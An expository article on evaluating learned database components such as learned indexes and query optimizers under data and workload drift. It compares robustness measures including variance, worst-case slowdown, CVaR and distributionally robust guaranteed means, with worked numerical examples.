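# Evaluating learned systems under distribution shift by the variance of their performance across workloads

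## Learned systems, workloads and distribution shift

A learned system is a computer system in which a trained model makes decisions that a fixed algorithm used to make, or produces the entire output. Training tunes the system to particular data and requests. Distribution shift is any statistical difference between the conditions in which the system was trained and those in which it is used, and it can make the system slower or less accurate than it was in testing. Evaluating a learned system under distribution shift means measuring its performance under several sets of conditions and examining the spread of the results and the size of any drop, as well as the average. Databases provide the clearest examples because a model's mistake often only slows the system and leaves the answer correct.

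### A learned index

A database index maps a key, such as a customer number, to the matching record, so the database does not have to read the whole table. If the records are stored in an array sorted by key, binary search can find a key by repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million keys. In practice, databases mostly use a B-tree, in which each node splits the remaining keys among many branches. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a B-tree over 100 million records with 100 keys per node. The first node narrows the search to a million records, the second to 10,000, the third to 100, and the fourth reaches the record. The number of levels depends only on how many keys there are, whether they are customer numbers or random digits.

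A learned index uses patterns in the keys that a B-tree does not. In an example from the same paper, a table holds a million consecutive keys starting at 1,000,000, so key 1,000,009 sits at position 10. Subtracting 999,999 from any key gives its position without a tree. Real keys have gaps and clusters, so the model has to approximate the cumulative distribution function F, where F(key) is the share of all keys no larger than that key. With N keys in the array, the predicted position is F(key) × N. The prediction is usually somewhat off, and a short search around it finds the exact position. *Querying in Constant Expected Time with Learned Indexes* (2024) calls these operations the predictive step and the corrective step. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020) that an imperfect model still yields a correct index if the range it returns is wide enough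 to cover its largest error.

So the gain depends on the size of that error. Kraska and colleagues measured lookups about three times as fast as a tuned B-tree's on the longitudes of map features, which rise fairly smoothly. Lookups were at best about twice as fast on the timestamps of a university web server, which are less regular because of lunch breaks and semester holidays.

Suppose that 100,000 new keys, from 900,000 to 999,999, now arrive just below the old ones in the gapless table. Every old record moves 100,000 places to the right, so the formula is wrong by 100,000 for each of them. A corrective search that starts at the predicted position, doubles its step until it passes the key and then repeatedly halves the remaining range needs roughly 34 comparisons. Plain binary search over the enlarged table needs 21, so the outdated index now makes lookups slower than having no index.

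If the same number of keys had been added at the top, from 2,000,000 upwards, the formula would have stayed exact. Kraska and colleagues make this point about logs, where new timestamps are always the largest. If the learned pattern continues, an insertion is a simple append and the model needs no change, whereas a B-tree has to do some rebalancing. Changes to the data harm a learned index only when they break the pattern in the model.

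A B-tree also models the data. Marcus and colleagues describe it as a way of memorizing the same curve F, and the database must update the memorized copy with every insertion. The update procedure guarantees that lookups and insertions take a number of steps proportional to log N, whichever keys arrive. Kraska and colleagues asked in an appendix whether a learned index could offer an equally strong guarantee when the distribution changes, and they left the answer to later research. They also noted that the more closely a model fits the exact positions of current keys, the less well it probably generalizes to future ones.

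Operators can refit the model, or collect new records in a side buffer and merge them into the main array from time to time. Both take work. In the original design, as *ALEX* (2019) describes it, even a single insertion in the middle requires copying the array and shifting every record to the right of the new key. How a learned index behaves under change therefore depends partly on when its operators refit it, and an evaluation that leaves out refitting omits some of the work the index requires.

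### Fitting a system to its workload

A workload is a defined set of requests together with the data and conditions under which a system serves them. For a prediction model, such as an image classifier, the equivalent is a test set or environment. In *Towards instance-optimized data systems*, Kraska (2021) uses the term "instance-optimized" for a system that adjusts itself to a given workload and data distribution without an administrator's help. He gives the example of a database built only for Walmart's online shop on Black Friday, which engineers would design very differently from a general-purpose product and could probably make much faster for that workload. Nobody can afford hundreds of engineers for every customer, so the hope is that models and automatic tuning will do the tailoring.

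Krid, Stoian and Kipf (2025) report in *Redbench* that instance-optimized components have entered production systems, and describe this as a departure from the older practice of designing databases for the worst case.

Peak performance is a system's performance on the workload it was trained or tuned on. A baseline is the conventional system or reference model used for comparison, such as the B-tree for the learned index. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Marcus and colleagues assembled their benchmark partly because researchers who lacked a good implementation of a competing design had been comparing their own designs with versions they had rebuilt themselves. It is easy to tune such a version poorly without meaning to.

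Distribution shift in a running database takes two main forms. Data drift is change over time in the stored data, as users insert, update and delete records. Workload drift is change over time in the requests and their arrival rate. (This is the standard term in the database literature, although a workload also includes its data.) *NeurBench* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for learned database components, distinguishes a change in the pattern of queries, such as which tables they combine and which filters they apply, from a change in how many arrive at once. Either can happen without the other. For example, a shop's sale can multiply the number of queries, while a new reporting tool can change their pattern.

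Zhao and colleagues also put a number on drift. Let P be the distribution before the change, P′ the distribution after it, and M the average of the two. Their drift factor is

d = [½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(P′‖M)] / log 2

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)), a standard measure of how far P departs from M. The drift factor is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. If the requests to a database go from half reads and half writes to nine reads in ten, d is about 0.15.

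With such a number, researchers can increase the drift in steps and observe how performance changes. They still have to measure performance, because the drift factor describes only the inputs and the damage depends on how the system uses them. In the index example, the 100,000 extra keys give a drift factor of about 0.05 whether they arrive at the bottom of the range, where they make the index worse than having no index, or at the top, where they have no effect.

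### The query optimizer

The learned index makes one small prediction at a time, and a modest error adds a few extra comparisons. Other components, such as the query optimizer, make choices with much larger consequences. A database query specifies a result but not how to compute it, so the optimizer chooses among execution plans, which are sequences of operations that produce the same result but differ greatly in the time and resources they require.

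Suppose a query selects all orders from customers in one town. One plan finds those customers and looks up each one's orders through an index, which takes, say, a millisecond per customer. Another plan reads the entire orders table once, which takes 20 seconds regardless of the town. The lookups take 0.2 seconds for a town with 200 customers, but 200 seconds for a city with 200,000, ten times as long as reading the whole table.

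The optimizer has to choose a plan before the query runs, so it relies on estimates of how many rows each step will return, called cardinality estimates. In the example, the two plans take equally long at 20,000 customers. An estimate of 2,000 when the true number is 200 is off by a factor of ten, but it does no harm because both numbers lead to the same plan. An estimate of 19,000 when the true number is 40,000 is off by only about a factor of two, but it leads the optimizer to pick the slower plan, which doubles the running time.

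Kraska divides an optimizer into a cost model, which predicts how much work a plan will take, a cardinality model, a set of rules for rewriting one plan into another, and a strategy for searching among possible plans. By his account, the cardinality model is the part that depends on the stored data, and most attempts at learned optimizers have concentrated on it. He also warns that estimates can become more accurate overall while queries become slower, which the town example helps explain. Neo, a system from his group at MIT, addressed the estimates, the cost model and the search together. But even a small change in the schema, the layout of the tables, might require retraining the whole model. The group's later system, Bao, keeps an existing optimizer and learns only when to switch some of its features on or off for a particular query.

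Data drift affects the optimizer through its estimates. The town grows, the model still predicts 200 customers, and the plan that was right last year now runs for minutes. The answer is still correct, so the delay is the only sign of an error. A slowdown after drift is hard to interpret without a baseline on the same workload, partly because a conventional optimizer also relies on estimates and can make the same mistake. A regression is a case in which the learned system does worse than its baseline.

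### What the usual benchmark measures

Most published performance figures for databases come from tests under fixed conditions. *Database management system performance comparisons* (2023), a systematic review of the literature, describes the typical benchmark as a sample database with a workload that simulates its use. The most common benchmarks measure throughput, the number of operations completed in a given time. The evaluation in *Epoch-based Optimistic Concurrency Control in Geo-replicated Databases* (2026) is typical. One of its two test workloads has two million records and an even mix of reads and writes. The experimenters raise the load until the system saturates, then average the highest sustainable throughput over five runs of 30 seconds each. Averaging the runs helps to reduce noise on that workload, but it doesn't measure how the system would perform on a different mix, such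 as one with nine reads in ten operations.

The choice of workload can make a comparison misleading even when none of the systems is learned. *Benchmark Framework with Skewed Workloads* (2023) presented six workloads that together produce every possible ranking of three well-known binary search trees.

The danger is greater with learned systems because they are designed to fit what they are given. Marcus and colleagues note that synthetic data are often surprisingly easy to learn, which gives learned indexes an unfair advantage. A benchmark can also be biased against learned systems. Kraska's group got no meaningful improvement over commercial optimizers on TPC-H, a standard benchmark for analytical queries, and Kraska suspects that the vendors had already tuned their products to it by hand.

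The workloads in standard benchmarks also stay the same over time. Ding, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2021) observe in *DSB* that TPC-DS, the successor to TPC-H, generates only static workloads with limited variation; one of its query templates takes only the year as a parameter and allows just five distinct queries. Their benchmark adds workloads that change over time. Krid and colleagues object that the drift in DSB is random and synthetic, and offer 30 workloads modelled on records of what Amazon Redshift customers ran. It is uncertain how well any of these workloads represent what a given user will run in future, but they expose a system to more than one set of conditions.

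The case for testing on many workloads is older than learned databases. *Interactive Analytical Processing in Big Data Systems* (2012) found such diverse behaviour in industrial workloads that it proposed a suite of workload classes instead of a single test. It noted that a system could then give up some speed on one type of workload for more average performance on another. A suite produces several scores, however, so evaluators must decide how to judge a system from them. In machine learning, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) pairs each fixed workload with a held-out variant, and a training method that fails on the variant gets no credit for its time on the original. Averaging the two times would be more lenient and might well produce a different winner.

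Summarizing a system's scores across workloads by their average or worst value can hide slowdowns that matter to users when conditions change. Kraska gives a hypothetical example that came out of conversations with cloud vendors. A traditional database takes 100 seconds to run a complex query. An instance-optimized one takes 5 seconds at first, then 60 seconds after it re-optimizes itself in favour of other queries. Its average of 32.5 seconds and its slowest time of 60 seconds both beat the traditional database. Some of the vendors would still prefer the steady 100 seconds, because they most fear a fast query suddenly becoming slower.

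## Measures of robustness and how they can disagree

Database engineers were trying to measure sudden slowdowns of this kind years before learned components arrived. In *Benchmarking Query Execution Robustness*, Wiener, Kuno and Graefe (2009) begin with a complaint that a query usually takes two hours but occasionally takes twenty. Their test forces the database to use one execution plan, so that the optimizer's choices don't affect the results. It then runs that plan with more or less data, with more or less memory, or while other queries hold locks. The running times form a curve, and the paper proposes three measures of its shape: graceful degradation, "consistency" and optimality.

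Graceful degradation concerns the slope of the curve and any cliffs in it. Performance degrades gracefully if it falls gradually as conditions move away from the expected ones. A performance cliff is a sudden large drop after a small change in conditions. One way to put a number on this is

e = log(t₂/t₁) / log(c₂/c₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are the running times under two neighbouring conditions c₁ and c₂, such as two data sizes. If 10% more data makes a sort take 10% longer, e is 1. If 10% more data makes it take three times as long, e is about 11.5. Wiener and colleagues saw both patterns when they timed sorting. On one database the time rose smoothly with the amount of data, while on another it jumped at the point where the data no longer fitted in memory. The jump moved when the memory size changed, so a test with a single memory setting would have put it in the wrong place for other users.

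"Consistency" here means how much performance varies across conditions, with a flat curve scoring best. Optimality is the distance from the best algorithm under the same conditions. A plan can have a perfectly flat curve because it is slow everywhere, and a plan that is the fastest over most of the range can still be unpredictable.

Slopes and cliffs only make sense if the conditions have an order, as data sizes do but a set of workloads such as searches, updates and monthly reports does not. *10381 Summary and Abstracts Collection* (Graefe, Kuno and colleagues, 2011), the record of a 2010 seminar on robust query processing at Dagstuhl in Germany, reports that continuous parameters such as table size proved much easier to handle than discrete ones such as the presence of an index.

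Variance does not depend on the order of the workloads, so it can be computed for any set of them, but it cannot distinguish a sudden drop in performance from a gradual one. For example, one system might take 13, 15, 19, 21, 25 and 27 seconds as the data grow in six steps, while another takes 15, 15, 15, 25, 25 and 25. Both have a mean of 20 and a variance of 25, but the largest increase between consecutive steps is 4 seconds for the first system and 10 for the second.

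### The formulas

Suppose an evaluator has run a system on n workloads and has a score xᵢ for each, where higher is better. Each workload has a weight pᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Evaluators usually set every weight to 1/n when they don't know how common each workload will be.

- Mean: μ = Σ pᵢxᵢ
- Variance: σ² = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − μ)²
- Standard deviation: σ, the square root of the variance
- Coefficient of variation: σ/μ
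- Minimum: the lowest xᵢ
- Average of the worst share α of the workloads, with equal weights: CVaR = (x₍₁₎ + x₍₂₎ + … + x₍ₖ₎)/k, where x₍₁₎ is the lowest score, x₍₂₎ the next lowest, and k = αn
- Slowdown relative to the best: sᵢ = tᵢ/tᵢ*, where tᵢ is the system's cost on workload i, such as its running time, and tᵢ* is the lowest cost that any available alternative achieves on it

The standard deviation has the same unit as the scores, while the coefficient of variation is unitless. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance, equals the mean when α is 1 and the minimum when α is 1/n, and lies between them for intermediate values of α. The slowdown gives one number per workload, and evaluators usually report the largest.

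Dividing by n in the variance treats the n workloads as the whole set of interest. If they are a sample from a larger set, statisticians divide by n − 1 instead.

### Three systems on five workloads

In the following example, A is a learned system that specializes in the first workloads, B is a conventional system, and C is a learned system designed to be robust. The scores are throughputs in requests per second.

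| Workload | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 52 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 51 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 40 | 49 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 48 | 50 |

A's scores add up to 350, so its mean is 70. Its deviations are 50, 30, 0, −30 and −50. Their squares add up to 6,800, and dividing by five gives a variance of 1,360. On workload 5, C is the fastest of the three systems at 50 requests per second. A handles 20, so its slowdown is 50/20 = 2.5, meaning it takes 2.5 times as long per request. The same steps give the rest of the figures.

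| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 50 | 64 | A |
| Variance | 1,360 | 2 | 74 | B |
| Standard deviation | 36.9 | 1.4 | 8.6 | B |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.13 | B |
| Minimum | 20 | 48 | 50 | C |
| Average of the worst 40% | 30 | 48.5 | 55 | C |
| Worst slowdown | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.6 | C |

Each system comes first on at least one measure. A leads only on the mean of all five scores. If the evaluator averages only the worst four, C leads by 61.25 to 57.5.

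Even the mean favours A only because the scores are throughputs. If each system handles one request at a time, A takes 8.3 milliseconds per request on workload 1 and 50 milliseconds on workload 5. With 1,000 requests from each workload, A takes 107.6 seconds in total, B takes 100.1 and C takes 79.7. A drops from first place to last because it spends nearly half its time on workload 5, its slowest. Converting the average times back into throughputs gives the harmonic mean, n/Σ(1/xᵢ), which is about 46 for A, 50 for B and 63 for C.

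The arithmetic mean of the throughputs is the correct overall rate if each workload runs for the same length of time, and the harmonic mean is correct if each brings the same number of requests. In the first case, the system serves fewer requests during a slow workload. In the second, it must complete every request, so a slow workload takes longer. An evaluator has to know which case describes the system's users.

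Measures of distance from the best have a similar problem. *Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, compares measures that planners use for water supplies and flood defences. One is regret, the difference between an option's performance and that of the best option under the same conditions. In throughput, the largest regret is 30 for A, 45 for C and 68 for B, so A looks best. In time per request, it is 30 milliseconds for A, 11 for B and 5 for C, so A looks worst. The slowdown is a ratio, so it is the same in either unit (2.5 for A on workload 5). That is a good reason to prefer ratios for computer systems, where both units are common.

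These five workloads are artificial, and measures may agree more often on real problems. McPhail and colleagues checked this on three planning problems by counting how often two measures ranked a pair of options the same way. For a water supply in Adelaide, with 72 options and 125 scenarios, the mean and the worst case agreed on only 41% of pairs. In the other two problems, on flood protection and irrigation, agreement ranged from 90% to 100% across four comparisons. So the choice of measure sometimes hardly matters, but an evaluator can't know that without calculating more than one.

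### Objections to variance

B has by far the lowest variance, but C is faster on all five workloads, so no user who cared about speed would choose B. McPhail and colleagues write that two options keep their order under any robustness measure if their relative performance is the same in all scenarios. If this means that one option beats the other in every scenario, the claim holds for the mean, the minimum and the worst slowdown, but B and C are a counterexample for variance.

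Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, consider the inverse of the variance as a measure of "regularity", and point out that in the extreme case, a program that is always wrong would be perfectly regular. At Dagstuhl, predictable failure was compared to a car that starts only in dry weather. Graefe and colleagues accept that predictably poor performance is somewhat more useful than unpredictable performance, but they do not call it robust.

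Evaluators can address this by reporting the variance together with the mean. C has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 8.6, so a score one standard deviation below its mean is still higher than B's mean of 50. Variance is then useful for distinguishing systems with similar means. Among programs that had learned to play Atari games, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found two with similar average scores, one of which was noticeably more consistent across games.

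Even if the mean and variance are combined into one measure, such as μ − λσ², the ranking still depends on the choice of λ, which is how much average performance the evaluator would give up for each unit reduction in variance. In the example, A comes first if λ is below about 0.005, C if it is between 0.005 and 0.19, and B if it is higher. The right λ can't be determined from the measurements, so it is better to report both the mean and the variance, and with only five workloads, to report all the scores as well.

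Variance also penalizes unusually good performance. Suppose an engineer improves B on workload 1 from 52 to 100 requests per second and changes nothing else. The variance rises from 2 to 409. With λ = 0.1, the combined score falls from 49.8 to 18.7, even though performance hasn't dropped on any workload. McPhail and colleagues mention that variance treats good and bad deviations alike, and that a combination of mean and variance doesn't always rise when performance does.

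Downside measures avoid this by counting only the low scores. One that McPhail and colleagues include, "undesirable deviations", adds up how far each score below the system's own median falls short of it. It stays at 3 for B after the improvement, but it is 20 for C and 80 for A, so B still beats C. A measure of shortfall from a system's own typical performance can't detect that the typical performance is poor. The minimum and CVaR can, because they use the low scores themselves rather than their distance from the median. However, they depend on fewer measurements. The average of the worst 40% here uses two scores, and the minimum uses one.

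There is a reason to count good surprises, though. Users get used to a fast query, and the vendors feared that it would slow down later. The improved B has a mean of 59.6, but without workload 1 its mean would be 49.5. Its average now depends on that workload remaining common. Variance reflects this dependence because it limits how far a small change in the workload mix can move the average. The extra 48 requests per second are therefore a fault if the evaluator is worried about relying on the average as a forecast, but not if the worry is slow requests.

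Reporting throughput per minute instead of per second multiplies every variance by 3,600. The coefficient of variation removes this effect, but it can still rank systems differently depending on whether performance is measured as throughput or time. Suppose one system serves 100 requests per second on four workloads and 10 on the fifth, and another serves 10 on four workloads and 100 on the fifth. Their coefficients of variation are 0.44 and 1.29 for throughput, but 1.29 and 0.44 for time per request, so the ranking reverses. Taking logarithms of the scores before computing the standard deviation solves both problems, because a change of unit only adds a constant and log(1/x) is −log x.

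Variance also depends on how the workloads are weighted. If workload 1 makes up 80% of A's requests-per-second score and each of the others 5%, A's variance falls from 1,360 to about 809, although A is as slow as before on workloads 4 and 5. Weights based on recorded use are defensible if that use will continue, which is doubtful under distribution shift. The minimum and the worst slowdown ignore weights, but they depend on which workloads the evaluator includes, and adding a single very hard workload can change them greatly.

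Run-to-run noise can also inflate variance. If an evaluator runs each workload only once and this noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 requests per second, B's expected variance nearly doubles.

### Separating hard workloads from fragile systems

The most important objection for learned systems is that variance depends on how much the workloads differ in difficulty, as well as on how fragile the system is. Reading a billion records takes longer than reading one on any system. Suppose a conventional database reaches 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 requests per second on five workloads, and a learned one is twice as fast on each. The learned system's variance is four times as high, even though it performs better on every workload.

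Dividing each score by the baseline's score on the same workload removes the difference. The learned system then scores 2 on every workload, so its variance is zero. In the main example, with B as the baseline, A's ratios are 2.31, 1.96, 1.40, 0.82 and 0.42, and C's are 1.44, 1.37, 1.30, 1.22 and 1.04. Ratios below 1 also show regressions, of which A has two and C has none.

The correction depends on a reliable baseline. If the conventional optimizer picks a very slow plan for some query, the learned system's ratio on that query will be huge even if its own speed has hardly changed. Evaluators who see a large spread in the ratios have to check which of the two systems caused it.

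Graefe and colleagues report that a working group at Dagstuhl distinguished "intrinsic" variability, which comes from the true complexity of a query in its new environment, from "extrinsic" variability, which comes from the system's failure to model the environment and adapt to it. The group argued that only extrinsic variability should count against robustness, because no system could avoid the intrinsic part. It proposed measuring the difference in running time between the plan that the database chooses and the ideal plan for the same environment.

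Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo approach the problem without a baseline. They sort tasks into groups by difficulty, compute a system's variance σₕ² within each group h, and define its generality as

γ = 1/Σₕ σₕ²

The paper's example is a pocket calculator that fails on numbers too long for its display. People still consider it a general tool for multiplication, but they wouldn't say the same of a calculator that could only multiply even numbers. The ordinary calculator's failures depend on difficulty, so its variance within each difficulty group is low. The even-number calculator would fail on both easy and hard problems.

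Measuring generality requires a measure of task difficulty, which is estimated from how a population of programs performed on each task and can therefore change when the population does. Difficulty groups with few tasks give unstable variances, and with a single group the measure reduces to plain regularity. Generality must also be reported with a measure of ability, since a program that solves only the easiest tasks can be as general in this sense as one that solves nearly all of them.

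When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the variance of the individual scores is p(1 − p), where p is the system's accuracy, so it adds no information beyond the accuracy itself. The spread that matters is in the system's accuracy across different test sets.

### The best available alternative and the ideal

Slowdown relative to the best system already corrects for workload difficulty, because every system runs the same workload, but it depends on which systems are compared. B's worst slowdown is 2.31 only because A is so fast on workload 1. Without A, it would be 1.44.

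Adding a system to the comparison can reverse the order of two existing systems. Suppose a fourth system reaches 150 requests per second on workload 1 and is slower than the others on every other workload. B's worst slowdown rises to 2.88 while A's remains 2.5, so B falls behind A on this measure after having been ahead.

Jayant Haritsa's tutorial *Robust Query Processing* describes a measure called Maximum Sub-Optimality. A query's selectivities are the shares of rows that its conditions let through. Maximum Sub-Optimality is the worst slowdown, over all possible selectivities, relative to an imaginary optimizer that knows the correct values. For one query in the TPC-DS benchmark on the open-source database PostgreSQL, the slowdown can exceed a factor of a million.

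Comparing a system with an ideal gives a result that doesn't depend on its competitors. Haritsa (2024), in *Robust Query Processing*, a survey with the same title as the tutorial, calls the move to an ideal a major conceptual shift, since earlier researchers had compared their methods with the best competing strategies of the time. The difference matters when all the available systems are bad, because each might be within 10% of the others but a thousand times slower than necessary.

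Comparing a system with the ideal requires knowing what the ideal is. A Dagstuhl group wanted to measure the gap between actual and optimal running time, but noted that it was unclear how to obtain the optimal time. Researchers can compute plans for many possible values when a query has a few uncertain selectivities, but no comparable procedure exists for a whole database under a changing load. The practical choice is therefore usually to compare the system with the best available alternative and list the competitors by name.

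Ratios also hide absolute size. A query that goes from 1 to 5 milliseconds has the same fivefold slowdown as one that goes from 1 to 5 minutes. Graefe and colleagues show three plots from an IBM experiment with a technique that revises a plan during execution when its row estimates turn out wrong. A plot of the overall distribution showed that most queries gained modestly and the slowest gained a great deal. A plot of speed-up ratios revealed the regressions but not how serious they were. A scatter plot of each query's time with and without the technique showed both the regressions and their severity.

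### The dispute over the definition

Measures of robustness disagree because researchers disagree about what the word means. *Visualizing the robustness of query execution* (Graefe, Kuno and Wiener, 2009), which charts running times over ranges of conditions as "robustness maps", defines robustness as the ability to handle unexpected conditions, but this leaves open what counts as handling them. The Dagstuhl seminar brought together 34 researchers, 16 of them from industry, partly to agree on a metric, but they did not unify their proposals into one.

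The proposed measures of robustness differed in substance. One group measured smoothness as the coefficient of variation of the gap between actual and optimal running time. A database that is exactly 10 seconds slower than optimal on every query gets the best possible score, 0, while one that is optimal on four queries and 1 second slow on a fifth scores 2. The group recognized that smoothness alone was not enough and asked for performance alongside it. Another group, studying tools that choose indexes, proposed the largest change in running time when the workload varies. A third multiplied the probability of each estimation error by the harm it does and added up the results, so a rare but severe error could count for less than a minor one that happens often.

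Another group at the seminar based its test on tractor pulling, a contest in which the load gets heavier until the tractor stops. The group planned to compare systems by the growing variance of their response times. *Tractor pulling on data warehouses* (Kersten, Kemper and colleagues, 2011) presents the resulting benchmark, which measures whether a system can keep processing while data volume, query volume and complexity all increase. A system could do well on this test and badly on a set of unrelated workloads at moderate load.

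Participants in one session noted that databases were already robust in the dictionary sense of being able to operate under a wide range of conditions, since they return correct answers under almost any. Researchers wanted something much stricter, near-optimal performance under a wide range of conditions, and someone suggested the word "roboptimal" for it. B is robust in the first sense but not in the stricter one, because it takes more than twice as long as A on workload 1.

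Haritsa frames the dispute as a series of questions, including whether improving the worst case while worsening the average counts as robustness, and whether the absence of performance cliffs is the right test. He answers that robustness perhaps covers all of these and that the choice should depend on the application. The 2024 survey repeats his questions and answer almost unchanged, so the field still had no agreed definition fourteen years after the seminar.

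Choosing a measure is still difficult when the choice is left to the application. If an operator promises a maximum response time, for example, the natural measure is the share of workloads on which the system meets that limit, but the ranking of the systems depends on the limit. With a limit of 30 milliseconds, B and C meet it on all five workloads and A on four. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, A meets it on three, C on two and B on none.

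## What variance says about a change in the workload mix

Variance alone can favour a uniformly slow system and penalise unusually good scores. But the mean and variance together bound how far a system's average performance can fall when the workload mix changes.

Suppose an evaluator has measured a system's scores x₁, …, xₙ on n workloads and given each the weight 1/n. An imaginary adversary now chooses new weights qᵢ to make the average score as low as possible, while the scores themselves stay as measured. The chi-square distance between the old mix and the new one,

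n Σ (qᵢ − 1/n)²

must not exceed a limit ρ. With five workloads, the distance is 0.25 if the adversary removes one of them and divides its share equally among the other four. It is 4 if a single workload takes over completely.

Let uᵢ = qᵢ − 1/n be the change in each weight. The weights add up to 1 before and after, so the changes add up to zero. The average score therefore moves by

Σ uᵢxᵢ = Σ uᵢ(xᵢ − μ)

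because subtracting μ from every score takes away μ Σ uᵢ, which is zero. The limit on the distance means that Σ uᵢ² is at most ρ/n, so the changes form a vector no longer than √(ρ/n). The deviations xᵢ − μ form a vector of length √(nσ²), by the definition of variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the products of two vectors' entries can't be further from zero than the product of their lengths, which is √(ρ/n) × √(nσ²) = √(ρσ²). So

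new mean ≥ μ − √(ρσ²)

The adversary reaches this limit by changing each weight in proportion to the workload's deviation, with the opposite sign:

qᵢ = (1/n)(1 − √ρ (xᵢ − μ)/σ)

This works as long as no weight becomes negative, which requires ρ ≤ σ²/(xₘₐₓ − μ)², where xₘₐₓ is the highest score. For a larger ρ the inequality still holds, but no real mix reaches the limit. The same steps work for unequal starting weights pᵢ if the distance is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ and the mean and variance are computed with those weights.

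The derivation comes from *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016), although they wrote it for losses, where high values are bad, and used it to train models with both a low average loss and a low variance. Minimizing the variance directly is difficult because it can have many local minima. The worst reweighted average is almost the same quantity and is easier to minimize. Their limit on the reweighting shrinks as the sample grows because it is meant to account for sampling error. A limit meant for distribution shift has to stay fixed, because more data from the old conditions don't make the new conditions more similar to them.

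Distributionally robust optimization judges a decision by its worst average over a set of possible distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. It lies between planning for the average under one assumed distribution, which may be wrong, and planning for the single worst outcome, which can be too cautious. Early work allowed every distribution with the given mean and variance, including very implausible ones. From 2013, researchers also used sets of distributions within a chosen distance of the recorded data, as in the derivation above.

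### The five workloads again

Systems A, B and C have means of 70, 50 and 64 requests per second and variances of 1,360, 2 and 74. For each system, the table gives the lowest mean the adversary can reach, which is the mean an evaluator can guarantee for shifts up to size ρ.

| Permitted shift ρ | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 64 | A |
| 0.045 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 62.2 | A and C |
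| 0.25 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 59.7 | C |
| 1 | 34.1 | 48.6 | 55.5 | C |
| 4 | 20 | 48 | 50 | C |

C overtakes A at a ρ of about 0.045. At that point, A's worst mix is 14% workload 1 and 26% workload 5, compared with 20% each at the start, so A loses its lead after a fairly modest change. At ρ = 0.25, the shares are 6% and 34%.

The simple formula is exact for all three systems up to ρ = 0.5. After that, the fastest workload drops out of the worst mix, first for B and then for A and C. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a version that covers larger shifts. Rewritten for scores, the guaranteed mean is the highest value, over all cut-offs η, of

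η − √((1 + ρ) × (1/n) Σ max(η − xᵢ, 0)²)

Only scores below the cut-off contribute to the sum. For A at ρ = 1, the best cut-off is about 89, so its scores of 120 and 100 no longer contribute. As ρ grows, fewer workloads contribute, until only the slowest does.

An evaluator who expects no change in the workload mix therefore needs only the mean. For a small change, the mean and variance are enough, and for an unlimited change, only the minimum matters. CVaR, the average of the worst workloads, is also the lowest mean an adversary can reach by changing the mix, but under a different limit on the changes. For example, the average of the worst 40% is the lowest mean an adversary can reach when no workload's weight may be multiplied by more than 2.5. According to Kuhn and colleagues, every risk measure that satisfies a standard set of axioms from finance and a technical condition is a worst average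 over some set of distributions.

The guaranteed mean avoids two faults of variance. It doesn't rank B above C at any ρ, because C is faster on all five workloads and so has the higher average under every mix. It also can't fall when a system improves on one workload. The earlier improvement to B on workload 1 greatly increased B's variance, but it raises the guaranteed mean at ρ = 0.25 slightly, from 49.3 to 49.5. The increase is small because the adversary removes almost all of workload 1 from the mix. The combined score μ − λσ² falls sharply in this case because its variance penalty can be larger than the drop in the mean that any change of mix could cause.

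Variance is also informative about random shifts, which matters because most real shifts aren't chosen to exploit a system's weaknesses. If one of A's five workloads disappears at random, the mean moves by 12.5, 7.5 or 0 requests per second. The root-mean-square change is 9.2, half the 18.4 that an adversary can cause with a shift of the same size. In general, a shift of size ρ in a random direction has a root-mean-square effect of √(ρσ²/(n − 1)), provided that no weight becomes negative. With 101 workloads, the adversary's effect is ten times the random one, so the guarantee becomes very conservative as the number of workloads grows.

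The adversary also chooses a different mix for each system, but two systems competing for the same users would face the same mix. An evaluator can account for this by applying the formula to the differences between their scores. A's lead over C is 45, 30, 5, −20 and −30 on the five workloads, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 814. The smallest shift that removes the lead is 6²/814, or about 0.044. This is close to 0.045 because A and C are slow on the same workloads.

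### How small a shift is enough?

Guaranteeing a mean requires a value of ρ, which measurements from a single period don't determine. Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose it an open question. They suggest dividing the available data into dissimilar groups and using the differences between them to approximate future shifts.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, start instead from the worst acceptable performance and calculate the smallest shift that would push the average past it. They call the size of this shift the system's stability. Engineers usually know what loss or error rate they can tolerate better than they know how large a shift to expect, which is why *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers stability measures more intuitive. Namkoong and colleagues compare the approach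 with the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which became credible partly because a hidden factor would have had to be implausibly strong to explain the data.

Rearranging the formula for the chi-square distance gives the smallest shift that lowers the mean to y, the lowest acceptable value. That shift is (μ − y)²/σ², as long as no weight becomes negative. If y is 60 requests per second, the shift is 0.074 for A and 0.216 for C. B's mean is already below 60.

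Namkoong and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. For a system whose cost R varies according to a distribution P, they define stability at a threshold y as

I(y) = the smallest KL(Q‖P) among all distributions Q under which the mean of R is at least y

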